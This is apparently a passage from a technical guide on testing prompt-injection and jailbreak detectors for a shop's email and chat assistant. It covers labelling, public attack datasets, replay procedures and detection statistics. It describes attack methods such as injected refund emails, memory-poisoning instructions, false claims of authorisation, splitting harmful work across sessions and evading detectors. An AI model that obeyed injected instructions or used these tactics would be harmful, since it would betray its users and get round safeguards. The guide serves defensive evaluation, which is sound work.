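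*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) proposes nine yes-or-no properties for describing an indirect injection, which give 512 possible combinations. They include whether the system trusts the source, whether the attack arrives in one piece or several, whether it waits for a condition, and whether it tries to change what the agent remembers. One publicly documented attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot stored an instruction in the assistant's memory that influenced later conversations. To reproduce that kind of attack, a fixture needs the saved memory and a later conversation as well as the original document.

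### What the label refers to

The label "attack" on the refund email could describe its text (it contains an instruction to the assistant), the sender's intent, or the outcome (the assistant issued a refund). These criteria often lead to different labels, so the results depend on which one is used.

The text alone is often not enough to decide whether something is an attack. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The agent should treat the sentence as content if the user asked for a summary, but follow it if the user asked the agent to do whatever the document says. A detector that reads only the document will give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. The sample record above therefore includes the employee's request. The sender can matter just as much, since an email asking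 for confidential figures may be routine from a colleague but an attack from an outsider.

Outcome labels are attractive because a program can assign them. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant and records how far each attempt got. The contest produced 208,095 unique prompts. About 29,000 of them triggered the assistant's email tool, and about 3,000 did so while evading the defence they faced. The contest therefore yields from about 3,000 up to 208,000 attacks, depending on the label. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) splits these outcomes into six labels, from the assistant retrieving the email to full success. Full success made up 0.814% of the first phase and 0.337% of the second. If only full successes count as attacks, a detector that called every message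 benign would be over 99% accurate.

An outcome also depends on the model and defence that produced it. If the shop labels a failed injection "benign" because its current model ignored it, the label may become wrong when the shop changes models. A detector trained on such labels would learn to pass attacks that happened to fail. Chang and colleagues label each injection by what it is designed to do, because that stays the same even when the agent's behaviour varies between runs, and they recommend reporting observed outcomes separately. For a fixture set, this means storing the intent in the fixture and the outcome in the results of each run.

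Labelling by intent doesn't settle whether an injection with a harmless aim counts as an attack. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn et al., 2025) separates the payload, which is what the attacker wants the model to do, from the trigger, which is the technique for getting it to comply. A payload can be as harmless as making the model print a silly sentence. When testing an injection detector, such an injection should normally be labelled as an attack, because an attacker who can make the shop's assistant print a silly sentence may be able to make it issue a refund. When testing a harmful-content detector, it should be labelled as harmless, since nothing in the text is harmful.

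Mixing up these policies can make a detector look much worse than it is. Zizzo and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation model, which looks for eleven categories of harmful content, as a jailbreak detector. It caught 17.1% of the attacks in their main test, although 97.2% of its flags were correct. Some of the attacks came from a game in which players try to extract a password, and a request for a password doesn't clearly fit any category of harm. Some of the missed attacks were probably real failures and others were outside the model's policy, but a single label can't separate the two. With `expected_triggers`, the team can mark a password request true for injection and false for harmful content, so a moderation model that lets it through is scored as correct.

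### Clues that give the label away

Correct labels can still produce a misleading test if the attacks and the benign cases differ in some irrelevant way. In an early version of the dataset in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the attacks were isolated sentences with a median length of about 20 words, while the benign cases were documents with a median of about 120. A classifier could reach near-perfect accuracy from length alone. The revised version inserts each attack into the middle of a benign document, so both classes have similar lengths.

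An instruction's position can also reveal its label. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a dataset in which both malicious and benign instructions appear inside a quoted block and after it. Inside the block there are 1,010 malicious and 858 benign instructions, and after it there are 707 malicious and 858 benign. A rule that labels everything inside the block malicious and everything after it benign would be right for 1,868 of the 3,433 instructions, or 54%, which is only slightly better than guessing. A team can run similar checks on its own fixtures. If a rule that uses only length, position or file format scores well, the team should fix the set before trusting any detector's score.

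### Measuring agreement between annotators

People disagree about labels, and a detector can't meaningfully score higher than the labels are reliable. The usual check is for two people to label the same sample independently. Raw agreement is easy to calculate but misleading when one label is much more common than the other, because two people who almost always answer "benign" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

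κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Shire and Kim checked 200 of the supposedly benign prompts in their benchmark. The first author judged 197 of them benign and three not clearly benign. A second annotator, who could not see those labels, agreed with the first author on 199 of the 200, and the published kappa is 0.85. These figures are consistent with this table.

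| | Second annotator: benign | Second annotator: not benign |
|---|---|---|
| First author: benign | 196 | 1 |
| First author: not benign | 0 | 3 |

The observed agreement is 199/200, or 0.995. By chance, both would say "benign" with probability 197/200 × 196/200 = 0.9653, and both would say "not benign" with probability 3/200 × 4/200 = 0.0003, so pₑ is 0.9656. Kappa is then (0.995 − 0.9656) / (1 − 0.9656), or about 0.85.

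If the second annotator had marked all 200 prompts benign without reading them, the two would still have agreed on 98.5%, but kappa would have been 0. Because so few prompts fall in the rarer class, a single label can also change kappa a lot. If the annotators had disagreed about one of the three prompts in the bottom right cell, kappa would have dropped from 0.85 to 0.66. A sample with more doubtful cases would give a more stable kappa.

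Annotators find it harder to agree on an attack's family than on the basic verdict. When two annotators sorted 150 of Shire and Kim's attacks into six families, they agreed on 80.7%, with a kappa of 0.758. The published results use the families only to break down scores, so errors in sorting don't affect the overall detection rate, but they would affect a claim that a detector is weak on one family, especially a small one.

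A language model can do some of the labelling. Abdelnabi and colleagues used one to label whether each prompt was a real attempt at an attack, then checked 200 of the labels by hand and found 198 correct. Both mistakes were very indirect attempts that the model had labelled as non-attacks. Such errors are rare, but they may be concentrated among the subtle attacks that are most important to include in a fixture set.

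### Public collections of attacks

Few teams have to write all their attacks from scratch. HarmBench and JailbreakBench are two widely used collections. According to Shire and Kim, HarmBench is a framework for testing whether models can be made to produce harmful behaviour, and JailbreakBench combines a curated list of harmful behaviours with a standard scoring method. Each listed behaviour is a goal, such as getting instructions for a weapon, so a team needs to pair it with a prompt to make a fixture. Both collections deal with jailbreaks, so they suit the shop's chat window better than its inbox.

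BIPIA, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover indirect injection. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes the attacks in BIPIA as instructions embedded in a host document, which is close to the shop's problem with emails. InjecAgent covers agents that call tools. AgentDojo simulates office, banking, travel and Slack environments, each with ordinary user tasks and attacker goals. Each pairing of a task with a goal is a test case. AgentDojo doesn't specify whether the system trusts the source of the injected text, so a team that imports its cases has to decide that itself.

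Shire and Kim point out that all five benchmarks measure the whole application and do not treat false alarms as a main result. The benchmarks' success criteria therefore don't transfer directly to a detector. For example, if the agent in an AgentDojo case ignores the injection, the application has succeeded, but the detector should still flag the injection.

A large fixture set can still cover few kinds of attack. LLMail-Inject has more than 200,000 unique attacks, but all were written mainly to make an assistant send an email, and some also to extract a figure from another message. Chang and colleagues used their nine properties to classify the attacks in nine benchmarks, and found that most were visible to the user, written in one piece and in plain language, unconditional, and not aimed at the agent's memory. Even across all nine benchmarks, 13% of the possible pairs of properties never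 occurred together. The shop could use the same properties to find gaps in its own set. For example, if its assistant keeps a memory between conversations, a set with no memory attacks leaves that risk untested.

The choice of attack collection can change a test's conclusion. Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection, had an attack success rate below 5% on earlier benchmarks. Abdelnabi and colleagues measured 32% when they replayed attacks from their contest, many of which read like ordinary work email. They attribute such gaps to the older benchmarks' small sets of template-based attacks, typically 100 to 1,000 examples.

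### Contests and password games

LLMail-Inject collected its attacks in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Its 839 participants made 461,640 submissions against 64 combinations of task, model and defence. The organisers disclosed how the defences worked and gave feedback on each attempt, so participants could revise an attack until it succeeded. Each record includes the phase, the combination attacked, the objectives achieved, the time and an anonymous team number, which is enough to reconstruct the conditions the attack faced.

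The subset of about 3,000 attacks that evaded a defence is biased against the contest's defences, because every attack in it got past the defence it faced. If the shop used this subset to compare one of those defences with a new detector, the new detector would have an unfair advantage, much as new models did on the Gray Swan benchmark. The larger subset of about 29,000 attacks avoids most of this problem because it includes attacks that triggered the tool whether or not a defence caught them.

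Gandalf is a game by Lakera, an AI security company, in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. Lakera's *Who is Gandalf* describes seven levels, each with a different defence. Since the game opened in May 2023, more than a million players have sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses. Entering the correct password shows that an attack succeeded, so the game produces outcome labels without annotators.

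In late 2024, Pfister and colleagues randomly assigned players of a research version of Lakera's game Gandalf to one of three models and one of three types of application. The levels progressed from no defence to defensive prompts, a word filter, a separate check by the same model, and finally a combination of these. The experiment collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users in five weeks. The columns in Lakera's *gandalf rct subsampled* dataset include the prompt, the answer, the model, the defence and which check, if any, blocked the exchange. A team can use them to separate attacks stopped by a check from those the model refused.

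Lakera also made Mosscap, a spin-off of Gandalf for the DEF CON 31 hacker convention. Lakera's dataset page, *Gandalf*, lists about 279,000 rows for it. This set is separate from the one from the 2024 experiment, which is similar in size. Another contest, held for the SaTML 2024 machine learning conference, asked teams to submit defences as well as attacks. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports 137,063 unique chats, which the organisers stored with the defences the chats were meant to break.

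Games attract many people with different ideas, and their attacks are much more varied than those built from templates. But a password is an unusual target, and players can fail thousands of times without consequences. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) warns that a guardrail may learn to detect a game's stylised patterns and still miss the data theft and social engineering of real attacks. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow domain limits what their results show. For the shop, a Gandalf prompt would be a reasonable test of whether customers can extract the system prompt, but a poor test of whether they can get fraudulent refunds.

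### Hard benign cases

Easy benign cases will expose a layer that blocks everything, but not one that blocks every message containing a suspicious word. Suppose the shop adds 100 questions about opening hours to its 100 attacks. A filter that flags words such as "ignore" and "override" will pass all 100 questions, so its false positive rate on this set will be zero. But it will block a customer who asks the shop to ignore an earlier email. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* criticises several popular public datasets because many of their benign samples are short greetings or simple factual questions.

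NotInject tests this weakness. To find suspicious words, Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, then picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words. A language model then wrote harmless sentences using the remaining words, and people checked the results. The finished set has 339 prompts, divided equally into those with one, two and three suspicious words. All four open detectors in the 2024 study scored below 60% on it.

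Newer guard models do far better, but several still flag harmless prompts because they contain suspicious words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false positive rate of IBM's Granite rose from 1.77% with one suspicious word to 10.62% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.54%. Each group has only 113 prompts, so 10.62% is 12 errors and 3.54% is four. Granite's upward trend is fairly clear, but the set is too small to rank detectors that differ by one or two prompts.

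XSTest and OR-Bench contain a different kind of hard case. XSTest has 450 prompts, including safe questions that sound dangerous and others that are unsafe. OR-Bench is a much larger collection of harmless prompts that look toxic. Both are designed to reveal models that refuse too much, so they suit a harmful-content detector better than an injection detector. For example, a question about killing a computer process contains nothing that resembles an attempt to override instructions. If the shop runs both types of detector, it needs hard cases for each.

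Hard benign cases written for a test may also be easier than real ones. The benign stress set in PIDS-Bench has 600 prompts written for it and 872 from public collections, all of them about security or related subjects. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on the ordinary test split but wrongly flagged about a third of the prompts from public collections. Training on extra hand-written benign cases almost eliminated false alarms on the hand-written prompts but left most of the false alarms on the public prompts. Shire and Kim caution that these rates come from deliberately difficult material and don't estimate how often a detector would be wrong in use. Still, the result suggests the shop should collect awkward messages from its own inbox rather than rely on invented ones.

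Pfister and colleagues found a similar dependence on the choice of benign data. They sent 1,000 ordinary prompts and 60 borderline ones through the Gandalf defences, and for most defences the share that got through differed greatly between the two groups. It makes sense to report the two groups separately. If the shop merged 1,000 ordinary messages with 60 borderline ones, a detector that blocked half of the borderline messages and none of the others would have a false positive rate of only 2.8%.

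### What attackers' own prompts look like

Attack collections mostly come from researchers, contestants and players, who may not behave like criminals. In August 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a rare analysis of prompts from people using AI for attacks. The prompts came from logs on computers running coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Most of the time, the user claimed to have permission and the model complied.

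Other users claimed to own the equipment they were targeting, or described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay people to report vulnerabilities. Some divided a harmful project into small tasks across several sessions. Others wrote a general claim of authorisation into the model's persistent memory so they didn't have to repeat it. Models sometimes pushed back, and one user then switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

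Public datasets often have a very different mix of attacks. In the dataset from *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, encoded, split and multilingual prompts make up 488 of the 811 attacks in the test set, or 60%. That mix is reasonable for a stress test, but a detector's average score on it would be a poor estimate of how it handles the behaviour in the Talos logs. A team can report the unusual attacks as a separate family and add more plain claims of permission.

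The logs are a limited guide to what real attacks look like. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains that Talos could study them because the attackers had exposed them by mistake. More careful attackers may write different prompts. The users were also misusing their own coding tools to attack other people's systems, so the logs are good evidence about jailbreaks but weaker evidence about how someone would inject instructions into a shop's inbox.

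Claims of permission also make labelling harder, because they may be true. Talos found what appeared to be a legitimate researcher who had recorded which systems a bug bounty programme allowed people to test. Some of the researcher's prompts served the same purposes as an attacker's. The shop has the same problem when a customer writes that a manager has already approved a refund. It could store this message as a hard benign case with an order record that shows the approval, and again as an attack with a record that does not. A detector that receives only the message cannot pass both, so the pair would show whether the layer uses the context. Attackers who divide their work across sessions pose a related problem. Each request may look harmless, so only a fixture that contains the whole sequence can fairly be labelled an attack.

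### Duplicates, versions and storage

Attack collections contain many copies of the same idea. More than half of the submissions to LLMail-Inject repeated an earlier prompt exactly, and many of the rest were small variations. When Abdelnabi and colleagues sorted the unique prompts into 500 clusters, the 20 largest each contained between 1,000 and 3,000 prompts.

Such copies distort scores. Suppose 40 of the shop's 100 attacks are variations on one refund email. A detector that catches all 40 but only half of the other 60 has a detection rate of 70%. If the 40 variations counted as one attack, the detector would have caught 31 of 61, or 51%. Deleting the variations would lose information about whether small changes can fool the detector, so keeping them under a shared group number is usually better. The team can then calculate a rate for each group and average the rates.

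Exact duplicates are easy to remove automatically, and Zizzo and colleagues did so both within and between their datasets. Removing them between datasets matters because public collections include material from one another. Rewritten copies need a record of where they came from. PIDS-Bench groups each original prompt with all its paraphrases and disguised versions, and keeps each group together when dividing the data into training and test sets. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* similarly gives both attacks in a near-identical pair the same number.

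A fixture set changes as people add attacks and correct labels, so every test result should be recorded with the version of the set it used. PIDS-Bench publishes a checksum for each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes even one label, the code no longer matches. For its own set, the shop could keep a short note of each change and rerun the previous detector on each new version. Otherwise, it might not be able to tell whether the detection rate dropped because the detector got worse or because someone added 50 difficult emails.

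The set also needs careful storage, because it contains working attacks and possibly private messages. Before releasing the Gandalf data, Pfister and colleagues removed prompts that a detector flagged for personal information. The dataset's licence prohibits using it against a system without the owner's consent. The LLMail-Inject organisers told participants in advance that their submissions would become public, and replaced team names with anonymous numbers.

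A shop that builds fixtures from real emails should replace names, addresses and order numbers with invented ones of the same format, since a detector may behave differently if these details are missing. It should also limit who can open the files and keep them out of any folder that its AI agents search. An agent that comes across a stored injection while summarising the company's documents could follow it.

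## Replaying the attacks and scoring each guard mode

In a replay, a team sends the same stored fixtures through the application once for each guard mode. If nothing else changes between runs, any difference in results comes from the mode or from chance. A replay needs only the fixture file, a copy of the application with dummy tools, and a program that saves every result. Deciding what to count and how far to trust the counts is harder.

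### The replay procedure

The team first keeps the exact version of the main model, the system prompt, the tools, the fixtures and the detector the same, so that only the guard mode changes between runs. It also resets the application after each fixture, because an attack might write an instruction into the assistant's memory and change the starting state for the next fixture. A dummy refund tool records each call without paying anyone, so the shop can safely let attacks run to the end.

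Freezing a detector can mean keeping its stored reference data fixed as well as its version, because rebuilding that data between two runs produces a different detector. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of a stored bank of reference prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that bank many times with randomly drawn prompts and kept everything else fixed. For one of the four main models they tested, the detection rate for one attack family ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the draw.

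The next step is to replay the attacks with the guard off to see which still work. Stored attacks become outdated because developers train newer models to refuse known tricks.

Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, published a small replay that illustrates the design. Its customer-support assistant searches four help articles, two of which contain injected instructions. Arize ran the same 14 messages through three modes: no checks, checks on the customer's message and the reply, and those checks plus a screen on every retrieved article. Direct attacks failed in all three modes. Without the unguarded run, a reader would have credited the checks with stopping them. The injections in the articles succeeded unless the retrieved articles were screened. Fourteen messages are far too few to estimate a rate, and Arize calls the exercise a demonstration.

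When no attack in a family succeeds without a guard, the guard's effect shows up in the share of attacks it blocks, not in the attack success rate. In Arize's test, the check on the customer's message blocked every direct attack in all but one family. Blocking them prevented no successful attacks in this test, but it saves the cost of calling the main model and would matter more if the shop moved to a weaker model.

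The team then reruns the fixtures in each remaining mode. A detect-only run records both the detector's verdict and the unguarded outcome, which is enough to estimate reasonably well what blocking would have done to a single chat message. This doesn't always work for an agent, because the guard can change what the agent does next. The shop's assistant may retry a blocked tool call with different parameters, and if the guard masks a passage, the assistant works from an altered email.

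Each run also needs repeating because the main model's outputs vary, and the guard's can too. In Arize's test, a language model acting as judge returned "safe" three times and "attack" twice in five identical calls on one borderline message. The calls used temperature zero, a setting meant to make outputs as consistent as possible.

The team should fix the number of repeats in advance and report both the average success rate per run and the share of attacks that succeeded at least once. An attack with a 20% chance of success per run has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (1 − 0.8⁵). If the shop rents its main model, it can also run each fixture in every mode before starting the next, so that an unannounced change to the model partway through affects all the modes about equally.

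Finally, the team grades each run twice, first by comparing the detector's verdict with the label and then by recording what happened. For the injected refund email, the second grade depends on whether the dummy refund tool received the call. The team should also record whether the employee got the summary they asked for.

### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what a team needs.

| Measure | Calculation |
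|---|---|
| Detection rate | Attacks flagged ÷ all attacks |
| False positive rate | Harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases |
| Precision | Attacks flagged ÷ everything flagged |
| Attack success rate | Attacks that achieve their aim ÷ all attacks |
| Task completion | Legitimate tasks finished ÷ all legitimate tasks |

Switching the shop from detect only to block changes attack success and task completion, which measure the whole application. Detection rate, false positive rate and precision should stay about the same, because they measure the detector.

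A modest false positive rate can block many tasks, because an agent may read several tool results during one task. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacks in them and ran fifteen detectors on the 339 results. A task counted as blocked if the detector flagged any of its results. An open classifier called ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the results, which would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks. This is close to what independent errors would produce, since a task with the average 3.5 results would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.699³·⁵). Some false alarms were on very plain text. PIGuard, another open classifier, gave the maximum attack score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password update.

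### A worked comparison of the modes

Suppose the shop replays 400 attacks. With the guard off, 120 succeed, so the attack success rate is 30%. The detector flags 340 of the 400, a detection rate of 85%. Of the 60 it misses, 36 succeed.

| | Succeeds unguarded | Fails unguarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the attack | 84 | 256 | 340 |
| Detector misses the attack | 36 | 24 | 60 |
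| Total | 120 | 280 | 400 |

With the guard set to block, the 36 attacks in the second row still succeed, which is 9% of the 400. A team that had only the two headline rates might try to calculate this figure by multiplying them. Zhang and colleagues do so with a measure they call the evasion attack success rate:

eASR = ASR × (1 − TPR),

where ASR is the attack success rate without the detector and TPR, the true positive rate, is the detection rate. For the shop, this gives 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5%, half the true figure.

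Zhang and colleagues describe eASR as the joint probability that an attack defeats the model and escapes detection. The product equals that probability only if the two events are independent. Here they are not, because 60% of the missed attacks succeed but only 25% of the flagged ones would. The correct probability is the share of attacks missed times the success rate among those missed, which is 0.15 × 0.60 = 9%. The two events are linked possibly because an injection written like ordinary business email can get past both the detector and the model. If heavily disguised attacks instead evade the detector but the model cannot interpret them, the formula gives a figure that is too high.

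The two rates alone only set limits on the share of attacks that both succeed and escape detection. That share cannot exceed either the attack success rate or the miss rate, and it cannot be lower than the attack success rate minus the detection rate. For the shop, that allows anything from 0% to 15%. The range is much narrower when a detector catches almost nothing, so the formula is least reliable for good detectors. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, attacks written to evade a detector called HiddenDetect succeeded 81% of the time, and the detector caught about 4% of them. The formula gives 78%, and the true figure is between 77% and 81%.

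*GuardrailAgent* (2026) avoids the problem by counting misses only among confirmed jailbreaks, meaning prompts that did produce unsafe content. It then counts how many of the missed prompts are caught by a check on the output. Measured the same way, the shop's detector catches 84 of the 120 attacks that work, or 70%. This rate is a better measure of the detector's protection than its overall detection rate of 85%.

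The shop also replays 1,000 harmless tasks. The assistant completes 940 of them unguarded, and the detector flags 5% of them.

| Guard mode | Attacks that succeed (of 400) | Harmless tasks completed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 120 (30%) | 940 |
| Detect only | 120 (30%) | 940 |
| Mask | 48 (12%) | 925 |
| Block | 36 (9%) | 893 |

In real runs, the off and detect-only rows would differ slightly by chance. Masking lets 12 more attacks succeed than blocking because the layer sometimes removes the wrong passage. But it also lets the assistant finish 32 more harmless tasks, since the assistant often doesn't need the masked text. The results for escalation depend on the employees who review the cases, so the shop could test that mode by asking them to judge flagged fixtures without seeing the labels.

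On these figures, blocking stops an extra 3% of attacks compared with masking and loses an extra 3.2% of harmless tasks. Those percentages are close, but the number of messages affected depends on how common attacks are. If only one message in 1,000 is an attack, a million messages contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless messages. Blocking would then stop 30 more attacks than masking and disrupt about 32,000 more harmless tasks.

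### Why most alarms can be false

The same arithmetic affects precision, and it lies behind McHugh's point about false alarms. Stefan Axelsson also analysed the problem for intrusion detection systems in 2000. If r is the share of requests that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = d·r / (d·r + f·(1 − r)).

Take a million requests that include 1,000 attacks, and a detector that catches 95% of them.

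| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.05% | 950 | about 500 | 66% |

At a 1% false positive rate, ten out of eleven alarms will be false. On a fixture set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. Precision on a fixture set depends heavily on how many attacks the team chose to include, so it makes more sense to measure the detection rate and the false positive rate on the fixtures, then use the formula with an estimate of how common attacks are in real traffic.

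*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that watch for misbehaving AI agents, calculates what share of each monitor's alarms are correct. In its test set, 8.1% of cases involve misbehaviour. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of them with a false positive rate of 5.6%, so about 60% of its alarms were correct. A pattern-based detector caught 86% but had a false positive rate of 78%, so only 8.9% of its alarms were correct. That is barely better than choosing cases at random, which would find misbehaviour 8.1% of the time. If only one case in 1,000 involved misbehaviour, fewer than 2% of even the judge's alarms would be correct.

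NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* shows the same effect on real data. It gives January 2024 results on two public datasets for two input checks in NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open toolkit for building response layers. About 31% of the texts in OpenAI's moderation dataset are harmful, compared with 7.2% in ToxicChat, a collection of user messages to a public chatbot. The "self check" uses a general model to decide whether to block the message. The table includes false positive rates calculated from the published accuracy and detection figures.

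| Check | Dataset | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self check | OpenAI moderation | 88% | about 44% | 47% |
| Self check | ToxicChat | 85% | about 35% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | OpenAI moderation | 66% | about 11% | 73% |
| Llama Guard | ToxicChat | 44% | about 2% | 67% |

The self check's precision fell from 47% to 16% on ToxicChat, despite a lower false positive rate, because a smaller share of the messages were harmful. If 31% of the ToxicChat messages had been harmful, the same detection and false positive rates would have given a precision of about 52%.

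Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading for the same reason. Llama Guard was 94.4% accurate on ToxicChat although it missed more than half of the harmful messages. A check that never flagged anything would have been 92.8% accurate.

### Thresholds and equal false positive rates

If a detector returns a score, its detection rate and false positive rate depend on the threshold. An ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and AUC is the area under that curve. The shop needs to know the detection rate at a false positive rate it can tolerate, which is one point on the curve.

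Default thresholds can be badly wrong. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores every bad case 0.40 and every good case 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 separates them perfectly, but the usual default of 0.50 catches none of the bad cases.

Comparing detectors at their default settings can also favor one that simply flags more. The pattern-based detector in *StepShield*, for example, had a detection rate of 86% but also flagged 78% of harmless cases. It is fairer to set each detector's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of harmless cases, such as 1%, and then compare how many attacks they catch.

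The team finds that threshold by scoring a set of harmless messages and picking the value that only 1% of them exceed. The team should then measure both rates on other fixtures, because a threshold usually performs slightly better on the data used to choose it. Zhang and colleagues used 200 harmless prompts to set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate, so it depended on about ten prompts, and at a 1% rate it would have depended on two.

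The choice of harmless messages often matters more than their number. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold of the MTK detector for a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, a curated set of instructions. At that threshold, the false positive rate on ToxicChat's real messages was 12% to 27%, depending on the main model. When they reset the threshold using real messages, the average detection rate with Llama 2 as the main model fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the original detection rate had come from a threshold that flagged too many ordinary messages.

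Their results also show why AUC is a poor basis for choosing a detector. For one attack family, MTK had an AUC of 0.94 but caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%. At 7.6%, it caught all of them. The missed attacks had scores clustered just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly caught the rest. At a target false positive rate of 1%, none of the four detectors in the study that read the model's internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although their average AUCs reached 0.96.

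Detectors catch fewer attacks at a low false positive rate when the harmless prompts resemble attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested the injection detector from LLM Guard, an open toolkit, on a mix of attacks and such prompts. The detector caught no attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate. The shop should therefore set its threshold using ordinary messages, in the proportions that customers send them. Otherwise, a few hundred harmless messages made to look like attacks could raise the threshold so high that the detector misses almost every attack.

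Even at equal false positive rates, detectors may rank differently on different sets of attacks. Liu found that at a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo's tool results. This comparison slightly favoured the detectors, because Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless texts he used for the test. The false positive rates at default thresholds were more consistent. Detectors that often flagged harmless tool results in AgentDojo tended to do so in a second agent benchmark too.

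### How much could be chance

The shop measured a 9% attack success rate with blocking on, but a different sample of 400 similar attacks would have given a slightly different figure. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for a rate p measured on n independent cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.09 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 6% to 12%. For a family with only 20 attacks in the set, the interval would be too wide for the team to conclude much.

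Repeating the runs narrows this interval less than the number of results suggests, because five runs of 400 attacks produce 2,000 results but still cover only 400 attacks. Near-copies of one email add less information than distinct attacks. The bootstrap, a resampling method, can account for this. A program draws 400 attacks at random from the set, allowing the same one to come up more than once, and keeps all five results for each attack together. It calculates the success rate, repeats the whole process perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates. If the set has groups of near-copies, the program draws whole groups. ProtectAI v2 would have blocked 69.1% of Liu's 97 tasks, and Liu resampled by task to get an interval of 60% to 78%.

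The interval formula fails when a detector misses nothing, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the interval has no width. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. A detector that misses none of 300 attacks therefore has a miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Arize's screen caught both of its poisoned articles, but with only two cases, the exact upper bound on its miss rate is 78%.

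The bound applies only to attacks of the same kind as those in the test. If the 300 fixtures are role-play jailbreaks, the result gives no bound on the miss rate for injected emails. If they are 30 attacks with ten close variations each, the bound may be nearer 10% than 1%.

By the same rule, the shop would need to run 6,000 harmless fixtures without a false alarm to be confident that its false positive rate is below 0.05%.

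Comparing two detectors on the same attacks can detect smaller differences between them than their separate intervals suggest. For example, the shop might test a second detector on its 400 attacks, with both detectors set to the same false positive rate.

| | New detector flags | New detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector flags | 332 | 8 |
| Old detector misses | 24 | 36 |

The old detector catches 340 attacks (85%) and the new one 356 (89%). If these results came from two separate samples of 400, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.09, which is weak evidence of a difference. McNemar's test takes into account that both detectors were run on the same attacks. It leaves out the 368 attacks on which they agree, since those don't show which is better, and uses only the 32 on which they disagree. The new detector alone catches 24 of these, and the old one alone catches 8. If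 the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.7% of the time. This is much stronger evidence that the new detector is better on attacks like these.

The same test works for two guard modes if each attack has a single outcome per mode. With repeated runs, the team can instead calculate the difference in success rate for each attack and bootstrap the average. It should also decide in advance which comparisons matter. If it makes 40 comparisons by testing four modes on ten families, about two would have p-values below the usual 5% cut-off even if the modes did not differ.

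### Errors in grading the outcome

A program can easily check some outcomes, such as whether the dummy refund tool received a call for the attacker's order. Deciding whether a reply contains usable instructions for a weapon is harder, and teams often use a language model to do it. The model's grading mistakes then affect the measured attack success rate.

These mistakes matter most when few attacks succeed. Suppose the grader recognises 95% of real successes but also counts 3% of failures as successes. If the true success rate is 9%, the measured rate will be about 11% (0.95 × 0.09 + 0.03 × 0.91). If a better guard lowers the true rate to 1%, the measured rate will be about 4%, and three quarters of the recorded successes will be grading errors.

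Tehabsim and colleagues found a much larger problem when they checked the HarmBench grader by hand. Of 40 replies it had marked as harmful, only three met their stricter standard of harm that someone could act on. The different standards explain part of the gap, but the gap was large enough that they left the automated harm scores out of their main results.

Arize found that the grader sometimes reported that the assistant had obeyed a hidden instruction even when the guard had removed the poisoned article and the assistant had never seen the instruction. The grader had misclassified an ordinary closing line as compliance. Arize now records such cases as failed attacks without running the grader.

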